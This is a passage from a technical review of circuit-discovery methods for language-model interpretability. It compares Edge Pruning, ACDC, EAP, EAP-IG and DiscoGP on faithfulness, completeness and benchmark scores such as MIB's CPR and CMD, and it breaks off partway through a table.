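This is possible because a circuit can contain the right nodes without the edges they need. The IOI reference also leaves out the MLPs, so a circuit can match its nodes and still lack the MLPs the heads rely on. Missing a single edge can make a circuit much less faithful. On subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of about 250 edges with one built from the measured effect of removing each edge. EAP's circuit overlapped with this reference more than EAP-IG's did, but was far less faithful, probably because it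 lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP.

They also ran circuits for one task on the prompts of another. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but many of these pairs had little overlap and almost no faithfulness, and some were close variants of the same task with plenty of both. Between these extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (such as "gems" for diamonds) had an overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. This score is the same in both directions, so it couldn't predict that the category circuit would be 61% faithful on capitals while the capitals circuit would be only 20% faithful on categories.

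### How to read a faithfulness–size curve

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, but a researcher must also consider size, since the full model is perfectly faithful. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues plotted KL divergence on held-out text against the number of edges for induction circuits. ACDC found every circuit on the frontier above 20 edges, though its advantage was slight.

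The axes differ between papers. Hanna and colleagues plot normalised faithfulness against the number of edges, so the best circuits are towards the top left, as long as faithfulness doesn't exceed 1. Bhaskar and colleagues plot KL divergence against sparsity, so the best circuits are towards the bottom right.

Sparsity can make large differences in size look small. Raising it from 96.8% to 98.8% reduces the number of edges kept in GPT-2 small from about 1,040 to 390, and raising it one more point, to 99.8%, leaves only a sixth of those. Plotting the number of edges on a logarithmic scale avoids this problem, because equal distances then represent equal ratios. Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect by testing circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the edges, and so on up to the full model.

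When two curves cross, neither method is better at every size. In the three-edge example of the previous section, EAP-IG found the better circuit with one edge and EAP found the better one with two. Curves also tend to converge as circuits grow. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* compared ways of ranking transcoder features and found that the gap between its three main methods had closed by 400 features. Comparing only large circuits would therefore miss a difference that matters in circuits small enough for people to read.

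A search can reach a low point on the curve by fitting its objective, without finding a real circuit for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues ran the same methods on networks with scrambled weights, which could no longer do induction. Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring could still find subgraphs that improved the score, especially with zero ablation, though the improvement was smaller than in the trained network.

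### The Edge Pruning comparison

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. They used separate examples to find the circuits, validate them and test them, so a method couldn't score well by fitting a few prompts.

| Task | What the model predicts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, one template | the indirect object | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| IOI, 30 templates | the indirect object | 200 | 200 | 36,084 |
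| Greater-Than | a later year | 150 | 150 | 12,240 |
| Gendered pronoun | "he" or "she", from a first name | 150 | 150 | 378 |

On one-template IOI and gendered pronouns, ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning had similar KL divergences at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was slightly better at high sparsity. On the other two tasks, Edge Pruning was much more faithful than the other two methods, especially in small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that one template or a choice between two pronouns is simple enough for ACDC's local decisions and EAP's linear estimates to work well. On Greater-Than, EAP did better than ACDC at high sparsity and still performed reasonably well at 99.5% sparsity.

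Edge Pruning's headline result is for IOI with 30 templates, where its circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8% and had a similar logit difference, with 2.65 times fewer edges. This ratio was measured at one level of faithfulness and could differ at another. It also depends on which circuits each search happened to find.

Bhaskar and colleagues also report that ACDC did worse at high sparsity than choosing between the two names at random, which they equate with a KL divergence of 0.69. This is $-\ln 0.5$, the divergence when the model is certain of the right name and the circuit gives it a probability of 0.5. But GPT-2 small is not certain. On Wang and colleagues' sentences, it gave the right name an average probability of 49% and the wrong one about a thirty-fifth of that. A circuit that split the names' combined probability equally between them and left all other tokens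 unchanged would have a KL divergence of only about 0.29, so 0.69 is a generous threshold. Exceeding it also doesn't prove that a circuit confuses the names, because the divergence could come from other tokens.

The next table compares the circuits each method finds with different numbers of IOI examples. All the circuits have about 1,100 edges, a sparsity of about 96.6%.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | KL, 400 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
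|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

ACDC improves slightly with more examples but was too slow to run on 100,000. EAP gets slightly worse, which suggests its weakness here comes from the approximation rather than a shortage of data. Edge Pruning is fastest on the largest dataset because its number of training steps is fixed.

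ACDC's 0.92 is hard to reconcile with the headline result. If ACDC's circuit at 96.8% sparsity was about as unfaithful as this one at 96.6%, then Edge Pruning, which matched it, also scored well above 0.69. Yet Bhaskar and colleagues say that Edge Pruning does better than random choice at high sparsity. Perhaps ACDC's results varied a lot between nearby thresholds. In any case, matching ACDC's faithfulness doesn't necessarily make a circuit faithful.

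Measuring faithfulness by KL divergence may favour Edge Pruning, which trains its masks to minimise it. This could explain some of Edge Pruning's lead over EAP, which can't use KL divergence and so ranks edges by a measure that ignores most of the vocabulary. It doesn't explain the lead over ACDC, which also uses KL divergence in its search. Edge Pruning also did better on the tasks' own measures, including logit difference on IOI. For Greater-Than, Bhaskar and colleagues added a stricter measure, because a circuit could get a high probability difference by always answering "99". The new measure compares only the ten years on either side of the cut-off, and Edge Pruning did better on that too.

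The results also illustrate the weakness of the older standard, ROC comparison against hand-found circuits. Edge Pruning's AUC for nodes was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on Greater-Than, so by this standard the methods are roughly equal on the two tasks where their faithfulness differed most.

### Compiled programs and a larger model

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known exactly. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two such programs, one that computes the share of x's so far in a sequence and one that reverses a list. It recovered both circuits perfectly. This is a useful check, but it does not show which method is better, because Conmy and colleagues had already recovered both circuits with ACDC. Both papers used zero ablation. With corrupted values instead of zeros, ACDC's AUC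 was only 0.68 on the first program and 0.20 on the second. Edge Pruning needed different training settings for each program, and Bhaskar and colleagues found the list-reversing program tricky to tune.

They then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, on true-or-false logic expressions. They found one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples, then tested each circuit on both kinds of prompt.

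| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| From instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| From example prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit's accuracy is within three points of the full model's on the kind of prompt used to find it. The shared edges make up 63% of the smaller circuit and perform well above chance alone, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But accuracy makes the circuits look closer to the model than they are. The instruction circuit gives the same answer as the model on only 90% of instruction prompts, and the examples circuit on 91% of example prompts. Some disagreements cancel out in the accuracy figures because the circuits get some expressions right that the model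 gets wrong.

This experiment shows that Edge Pruning can find very sparse circuits in a large model. It doesn't show that other methods would do worse, because Bhaskar and colleagues didn't run ACDC or EAP on this model.

### Ranking first, then pruning

Edge Pruning is slow compared with EAP when there are only a few hundred examples. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method first, and Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. Their method uses EAP with a lenient cut-off to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. It also sets the initial masks from the EAP scores, so higher-scoring edges start closer to being kept.

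They tested it on IOI in GPT-2 small at about 94% sparsity, which leaves roughly 1,950 edges.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not given | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 49 minutes |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 26 minutes |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and gives nearly the same results. Gu and colleagues found that it kept all four S-inhibition heads, whereas EAP alone lost some of them at high sparsity. That loss fits Syed and colleagues' finding that edges from these heads tend to score near zero. In the hybrid, EAP's first cut is lenient enough to keep these edges, so Edge Pruning can assess them together with the edges they interact with.

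Gu and colleagues say that their results challenge a fundamental trade-off between speed and faithfulness, but one circuit size on one task is too little evidence for this. The circuit, at 94% sparsity, is also large for these comparisons, and Edge Pruning's advantage over faster methods was greatest in much smaller circuits. The hybrid might do equally well at those sizes, but finding out would require measuring its faithfulness across a range of sizes. The first cut-off, which they did not optimise, probably matters more for small circuits, since a stricter cut saves more time but risks removing edges that matter only in combination.

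### Faithful circuits that miss the model's errors

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of IOI circuit on the same prompts. For Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, they chose the smallest circuit they had evaluated that recovered at least 85% of the model's logit difference on validation data. They also checked how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. These are the results when the ablated parts take their values from a sentence with three different names:

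| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Same choice, model right | Same choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.00 | 93.7% | 17.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 0.89 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.91 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Hand-found | 26 heads | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

The Edge Pruning row covers three runs. EAP-IG needed about 25 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to pass 85%. The true ratio may be smaller, because EAP-IG's 6,498 edges are exactly 20% of the model. If Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed fractions here as on their other tasks, the next smaller size was 10%, and EAP-IG could have passed 85% anywhere between the two. Even then, it would need at least 12 times as many edges as Edge Pruning. Makou and colleagues also found that EAP-IG needs many more edges than ACDC for similar faithfulness.

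Edge Pruning would clearly rank first on an ordinary faithfulness–size plot, since its circuits are both the smallest and the most faithful. But they reproduce the fewest of the model's errors. They predict the right name on more than four fifths of the prompts where GPT-2 small predicts the wrong one. This barely affects the average logit difference, because the model made only 884 errors on 100,000 prompts.

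The comparison is somewhat unfair to Edge Pruning because EAP-IG's circuit is much larger, so we would expect it to reproduce more of both the model's correct answers and its errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting faithfulness against size separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, and they did this for several other models and tasks. In Gemma-2, a two-billion-parameter model, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors on multiple-choice science questions.

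Part of this gap arises because models tend to be less decisive when wrong, so a small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared only prompts on which the model was similarly decisive, the gap shrank in several of the science-question tests, but it remained in every IOI circuit they tested.

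## Why smaller circuits leave out parts the model uses

Suppose two parts of a model can each do the same job. Either one is enough for a faithful circuit, so a penalty on size removes the other. If the model uses both, the smaller circuit is incomplete, even though it looks better on a faithfulness–size plot. How much this matters for language models depends on how common such pairs are and whether models use both parts when one would be enough.

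### The incompleteness score

Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same nodes from the circuit and from the full model. For a set $K$ of nodes in the circuit $C$, the incompleteness score is

$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\bigr|,$$

where $M$ is the full model and $F$ is the average logit difference. A complete circuit has a low score for every $K$. When $K$ is empty, the score is just the gap in faithfulness.

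For the redundant pair $a$ and $b$, the circuit $\{a\}$ has an incompleteness score of 1 when $K = \{a\}$, because the model still has $b$. In general, $C\setminus K$ differs from $M\setminus K$ only in that the researcher has also ablated the nodes outside the circuit. A high score therefore means those nodes matter once $K$ is removed.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. Of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues added to the circuit as backups, four behave much like name movers on the IOI sentences. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they did not establish what causes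 the redundancy or how it works.

### A smaller IOI circuit that looks better

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that has no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit has 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's is 0.46 away. The smaller circuit is half the size and more faithful, so the 26-head circuit would not be on the frontier.

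The small circuit's logit difference is probably this close to the model's partly because the effects of its omissions offset each other. Removing only the negative name movers from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference above the model's, so removing the other eleven heads as well must lower it again.

The incompleteness score ranks the circuits differently. When Wang and colleagues removed the same random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from the full model and the 13-head circuit, the full model did much better. Without the name movers, for example, the small circuit has no heads left to copy the name. The 26-head circuit had low incompleteness scores on all these tests.

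The larger circuit did badly when Wang and colleagues searched for damaging sets of heads. They built each set $K$ one head at a time, choosing each head from ten random candidates, and found scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The 13-head circuit had similarly high scores under this search, so the larger circuit's additional heads help with the obvious removals but not with the worst ones. One of the damaging sets has only four heads: a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads. Because the sets mix different classes of heads, Wang and colleagues could not tell what the circuit was missing.

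Even 3.09 may not be the maximum. The published pseudocode selects the head whose removal most changes the circuit's performance, not the one whose removal most widens the gap between the circuit's performance and the model's. If Wang and colleagues ran the search as published, a search for the widest gap could find higher scores.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues explain incompleteness by classifying how several edges into the same node combine. If two edges form an AND gate, the node is active only if both edges are. If they form an OR gate, the node is active if at least one edge is. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately.

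The usual way to test an edge is to run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt that edge. One can also run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the edge's clean value. The two procedures detect different gates:

| Gate | Corrupting one edge in a clean run | Restoring one edge in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | switches the receiver off | no effect |
| OR | no effect | switches the receiver on |
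| ADDER | weakens the receiver | strengthens the receiver |

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning normally corrupt a clean run, so they find the AND and ADDER edges but miss at least one edge of each OR gate, as in the earlier example $a + b - ab$. Chen and colleagues propose running each search twice, once corrupting a clean run and once restoring a corrupted one. They label an edge AND if only the corrupting search finds it, OR if only the restoring search does, and ADDER if both do.

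They checked these labels on IOI by ablating one or both edges into a receiver and measuring the receiver's remaining effect on the output, as a change in KL divergence. Ablating either edge lowered the effect from 0.50 to 0.04 or less in one AND gate, from 0.28 to 0.27 in an OR gate, and from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36, depending on the edge, in an ADDER gate. Ablating both edges lowered it to 0 in all three.

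The type of gate also seems to match what the heads do. In the IOI circuits that ACDC found, OR gates almost always combine heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates tend to combine heads from different classes. We would expect this pattern if the heads that feed an OR gate duplicate each other.

The three types don't cover every case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that XOR gates don't fit. Another exception is a receiver that is active when at least two of its three edges are intact. Corrupting one edge in a clean run leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one in a corrupted run gives only one, which is too few. Neither change affects the receiver, although the three edges together determine whether it is active.

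### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues combine the two searches by adding the objectives. For ACDC, they add the change in KL divergence from corrupting an edge to the change from restoring it, and compare the total with the threshold. For Edge Pruning, they train one set of masks for each direction and average the two sets. Combining the searches at most doubles the running time.

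One fix for EAP is to add the gradient on the corrupted prompt to the gradient on the clean one. For an OR gate, $a + b - ab$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The total is 1, so EAP now detects both edges. An AND gate, $ab$, also gives a total of 1, but an ADDER gate, $a + b$, gives 2. A researcher who keeps only the top-scoring edges will therefore tend to lose OR edges before ADDER edges of the same strength.

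When both use the same measure of performance, this sum ranks the edges in the same order as the average of the two gradients, which Hanna and colleagues had already tested.

Chen and colleagues then removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and measured how well the rest of the model did the task. If the circuit is complete, the rest should do badly. These are the accuracies on IOI:

| Method | Edges removed | Corrupting search | Restoring search | Both |
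|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 500 | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 500 | 61% | 41% | 38% |
| EAP | 1,000 | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 500 | 55% | 43% | 43% |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 32% | 27% | 26% |

EAP improves the most, as the theory predicts, because its usual version misses OR gates entirely. Removing 500 edges found by the combined search does about as much damage as removing 1,000 found by the usual one. But the restoring search achieves most of this improvement by itself. Adding the corrupting search makes the circuits more faithful, because circuits from the restoring search alone lack AND edges and reproduce the model badly.

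The combined circuits also vary less between runs. At 1,000 edges, Edge Pruning's IOI circuits from different random seeds differed by about 90 fewer edges on average when the search ran in both directions. This fits the idea that the usual search makes an arbitrary choice in each OR gate.

### What completeness costs in edges

A faithful circuit needs only one of an OR gate's $n$ edges, while a complete circuit needs all $n$. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which an AND gate and an OR gate, with two edges each, feed an ADDER gate. The network has six edges, and the smallest faithful circuit has five, because it needs only one of the OR edges.

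Their experiments compare circuits of equal size, so they don't directly measure how many extra edges completeness requires, but the results allow a rough estimate. In the circuits from the two-way ACDC search, the three types of edge are about equally common, so about a third are OR edges. Every OR gate has at least two edges, so keeping only one per gate would remove at least half of the OR edges. If the labels are right, between about a sixth and a third of the edges in such a circuit make it more complete without making it more faithful.

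On a faithfulness–size plot, those edges only count against a circuit. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues conceded that their circuits were not significantly more faithful than existing ones, which made it hard to show that they were better. This is a limitation of the measure more than of the circuits, because adding a second edge that does the same job as the first doesn't raise faithfulness.

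### Removing the whole circuit

The removal test that Chen and colleagues used is simpler than the incompleteness score. Yu, Niu and colleagues adopted the removal test for circuits in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) because they considered a random sample of sets $K$ unreliable. Chen and colleagues later compared the two tests over five runs of each discovery method. With five sampled sets, ACDC's incompleteness score had a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.6. With thirty sets, the standard deviation was still 0.6, compared with 0.13 for the removal test.

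The removal test is more stable because it always checks the same set $K$, the whole circuit, but it can't reveal the kind of four-head set that was a problem for the IOI circuit. A circuit can also pass with only one edge from each AND gate, since removing that edge breaks the gate. Passing is therefore informative only if the circuit is also faithful.

Yu and colleagues built the test into a discovery method called DiscoGP. Like Edge Pruning, it trains a mask for every edge, and it can also mask individual weights. It minimises

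$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the model's answer, and the last penalises size. The middle term penalises the rest of the model, run without the circuit, unless it assigns the possible answers equal probability. If the circuit has only one edge of a redundant pair, the rest of the model can still do the task using the other, so this term favours including both edges in the circuit. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$ determine whether this effect outweighs the penalty on size.

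The next table compares DiscoGP with ACDC in GPT-2 small. In the syntactic agreement task, the model has to choose a word such as "themselves" over "herself" after "Many girls insulted". Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ACDC | 3.02% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
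| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.87% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| IOI | ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| IOI | DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

DiscoGP's circuits are clearly more accurate, although the comparison puts ACDC at a disadvantage because ACDC selects edges by swapping in corrupted values, while Yu and colleagues evaluated the circuits with zero ablation. The evidence that DiscoGP's circuits are more complete is much weaker. Yu and colleagues state that models still perform adequately after the removal of circuits found by existing methods, but removing ACDC's circuits leaves the model close to guessing on both tasks. On IOI, removing the edges-only DiscoGP circuit does less damage than removing ACDC's.

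The completeness term aims for uncertainty, and on agreement ACDC's 54.6% meets that aim better than DiscoGP's 21.0%, because a model with no relevant information would score about 50%. A model that scores 21% chooses the wrong word four times out of five, so it still has information about the right one. DiscoGP has a clear advantage on a third task, factual questions with many possible answers, where accuracy after removal was about 0.3%, compared with 5.0% for ACDC.

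### Different circuits for the same task

If a model has many duplicate parts, a search should be able to find quite different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests this with DiscoGP. After finding one circuit, the method searches again with a penalty on every edge it has already used. On IOI, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, with 96 edges in common. Both chose the right name every time. The shared edges make up 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined, and the figure for the other tasks was between 5% and 11%.

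This overlap is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share, though the paper describes it as close to chance. The search was designed to avoid overlap, so some edges seem to be hard to replace.

Both circuits also pass the removal test. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges, and the second gets every sentence right when it runs alone. Yet the remaining model gets only 46.2% right. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 shared edges, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with it when they are active. In either case, the first circuit passes the test while lacking nearly all of another circuit that can do the task, so passing can't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

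Twenty IOI circuits, averaging about 930 edges each, had only eleven edges in common, but those eleven alone gave the right name over 90% of the time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* then reduces the eleven to three, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. These three edges alone reach 86.7% accuracy.

This is strange, because head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score. A likely explanation is that the circuit keeps only the edge into the head's value input. With zeros for its query and key, the head attends equally to every token. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer in a way the full model does not.

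That possibility weakens the paper's conclusion that the different circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation. The circuits' accuracy shows that several sets of edges can each do the task when everything else outputs zero, but not that the model uses each set on an ordinary sentence.

The three edges also behave like the two-out-of-three gate described above. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduces it to about 31%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* correctly emphasises that no single edge is indispensable, but the three clearly matter as a group. When the search could not use any of them, it found no accurate circuit for IOI as a whole, though it did find accurate circuits when it treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

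Circuits can differ more between runs when they only have to give the right answer than when they have to match the model's whole output. When Edge Pruning trained only on getting the answer right, its IOI circuits averaged 320 edges, with 35 common to every run. When it trained on the usual KL divergence, they averaged about 500 edges, with 226 common to every run.

Even a strict criterion can allow many circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. Because the search was exhaustive, a flawed search can't explain the variety.

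### Whether backups belong in a circuit

One could object that an account of normal behaviour should leave out a backup that does nothing on normal inputs. GPT-2 small runs without its name movers only when a researcher ablates them, so the incompleteness score penalises a circuit for its behaviour in situations that don't otherwise arise. This objection seems right if the goal is to explain how the model chooses "Mary" or to predict its answers to similar sentences, and the smaller circuit is then the better choice.

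But the reply applies only to parts that are idle. In the example $a + b - ab$, both edges are active on the clean prompt, so a circuit with only $a$ explains the model no better than one with only $b$. Researchers can't tell an idle backup from an active duplicate by ablating one part, because the output stays the same in both cases. They have to examine what the part contributes when nothing is ablated. Wang and colleagues did this for IOI and found that the heads that took over from the name movers were mostly idle before the ablation, but already had a slightly positive effect.

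The smaller circuit is also a poor guide to changing the model. Ablating the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from doing IOI would barely affect its performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a complete circuit could also help when one task relies on an edge that a second task needs removed. If the edge belongs to an OR gate in the first task, it can be removed without disrupting that task. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation need only support prediction or control. Even then, the two aims can favour different circuits, because predicting behaviour on normal inputs may require only one copy of a mechanism, while controlling the model may require all of them.

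Another reply is that minimality never required leaving out backups, because the conditional test that Wang and colleagues designed counts both components of a redundant pair as necessary. A circuit can therefore be complete and also minimal in this sense. The two goals conflict only when researchers compare circuits by size.

This is correct, and it suits a researcher who wants an inventory of everything the model can draw on for a task. It doesn't help with common methods such as ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, because they don't apply the conditional test, and passing it doesn't improve a circuit's position on a faithfulness–size plot. For an inventory, comparing sizes makes sense only among circuits that have passed the same completeness test. Otherwise the 13-head IOI circuit ranks above the 26-head one because it omits the backups that the larger circuit was meant to include.

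## Reducing a curve to one number

A benchmark that covers many models and tasks produces too many curves to compare by eye, so researchers often reduce each one to a single number. Two common summaries come from MIB, in which Mueller and colleagues tested discovery methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

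### Two areas

Both summaries use normalised faithfulness, $f$, where 0 is the fully ablated model's logit difference and 1 the full model's. Each method has to produce a circuit $C_k$ at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. The two scores are then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - f(C_k)\bigr|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best. The curve has only ten points, so Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas by the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends and adds up the results.

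They average over size so that the threshold for including a component doesn't affect the comparison. With a single threshold, a method might win only because that threshold suited it. They also argue that the area captures faithfulness and minimality together, since a method that reaches a high $f$ with few edges has more area under its curve. But averaging replaces the choice of one size with a choice of how much weight each size gets, and the integral gives every percentage point of edges the same weight.

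The two scores exist because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR suits finding the components that help the model do a task, while CMD suits explaining everything the model does on the task, including the effects of components that make it perform worse.

If $f$ never exceeds 1, CMD is simply 1 minus CPR, and the two scores rank methods in the same order. (With a smallest size of 0.1%, the 1 is really 0.999.) In general,

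$$\text{CPR} + \text{CMD} = 1 + 2 \times (\text{area of the curve above } 1),$$

so the scores disagree only when circuits outperform the model.

### Circuits that outperform the model

A circuit can easily exceed $f = 1$ by leaving out components that work against the right answer, as the IOI circuit does without its negative name movers. The excess can be large. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences whose beginnings suggest the wrong structure. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. They used sparse autoencoders to look for the features that decide between the two readings in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's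 activations as a larger set of more interpretable features.

Their circuit of 65 features for these sentences had $f = 3.48$, meaning that it moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from the ablated model's value as the full model did. Hanna and Mueller think it lacked many of the features that favour the comma. When they lowered the threshold to admit more features, $f$ moved towards 1, though not steadily, and came close only with many hundreds of features. Averaging a ratio over sentences may also have contributed to the high value, because the ratio can be huge for any sentence on which the full model barely differs from the ablated one.

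A circuit with $f = 3.48$ adds about three and a half times as much to CPR as a perfect match does. In CMD it counts as an error of 2.48, which is worse than the error of 1 for recovering nothing. CPR also lets an excess at one size make up for failure at another. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 20% of the edges and then reach $f = 3$ at 50%. Its CPR is 1.45, while a method that matches the model exactly at every size scores 1.

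MIB's code separates the scores further by computing them on different families of circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) notes that the code ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which leaves the harmful edges until last, but by absolute score for CMD. The published numbers confirm that the families differ. For any one family, CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD, so a CMD of 0.04 would limit CPR to at most 1.04. Yet *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2 with a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. A method with good scores on both measures therefore hasn't necessarily found any circuits that do well on both.

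### The benchmark's results

The next table shows some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report, where lower is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run |
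| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Node patching with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

They conclude that EAP-IG generally does best on both scores. Its lead on CMD is small, with an average of 0.070 across the eleven columns of the full results, against 0.082 for plain EAP. The gap on CPR is wider. For example, Arad and colleagues report 1.85 for EAP-IG and 1.20 for plain EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small.

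Exact edge patching has the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small but does badly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures the effect of removing each edge instead of estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor result may be due to their running the method on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many at once, as with the redundant pair $a$ and $b$. But UGS, which learns a mask over many edges together, isn't the best method either, so interactions between edges probably aren't the whole explanation.

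Node circuits do poorly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a small budget buys very few nodes.

The random controls score between 0.68 and 0.75 on CMD. The upper figure is about what a method would score if its circuits recovered nothing at the nine sizes below 100%. Its error would be 1 from 0.1% to 50%, which contributes 0.499. At 100% the circuit is the whole model, so the error is always 0. The trapezoidal rule draws a line from 1 down to 0 across the last interval, which adds 0.25 and brings the total to 0.749.

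### How the axis decides the winner

That last interval, from 50% to 100% of the edges, covers half of the axis. All sizes below 1% together cover less than a hundredth of it, although they include nearly all the circuits a person could hope to read.

The table compares two invented methods. Method A has $f$ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the edges, 0.9 from 1% to 50%, and 1 at 100%. Method B has $f = 0$ up to 1% and $f = 1$ from 2% onwards. At 1% of the edges, about 325 in GPT-2 small, A recovers 90% of the model's performance and B recovers none. The table gives each range's contribution to CMD, first on MIB's linear axis and then on a logarithmic one, where each interval's width is the logarithm of the ratio of its endpoints, scaled so that the widths sum to 1.

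| Range of sizes | A, linear | B, linear | A, logarithmic | B, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
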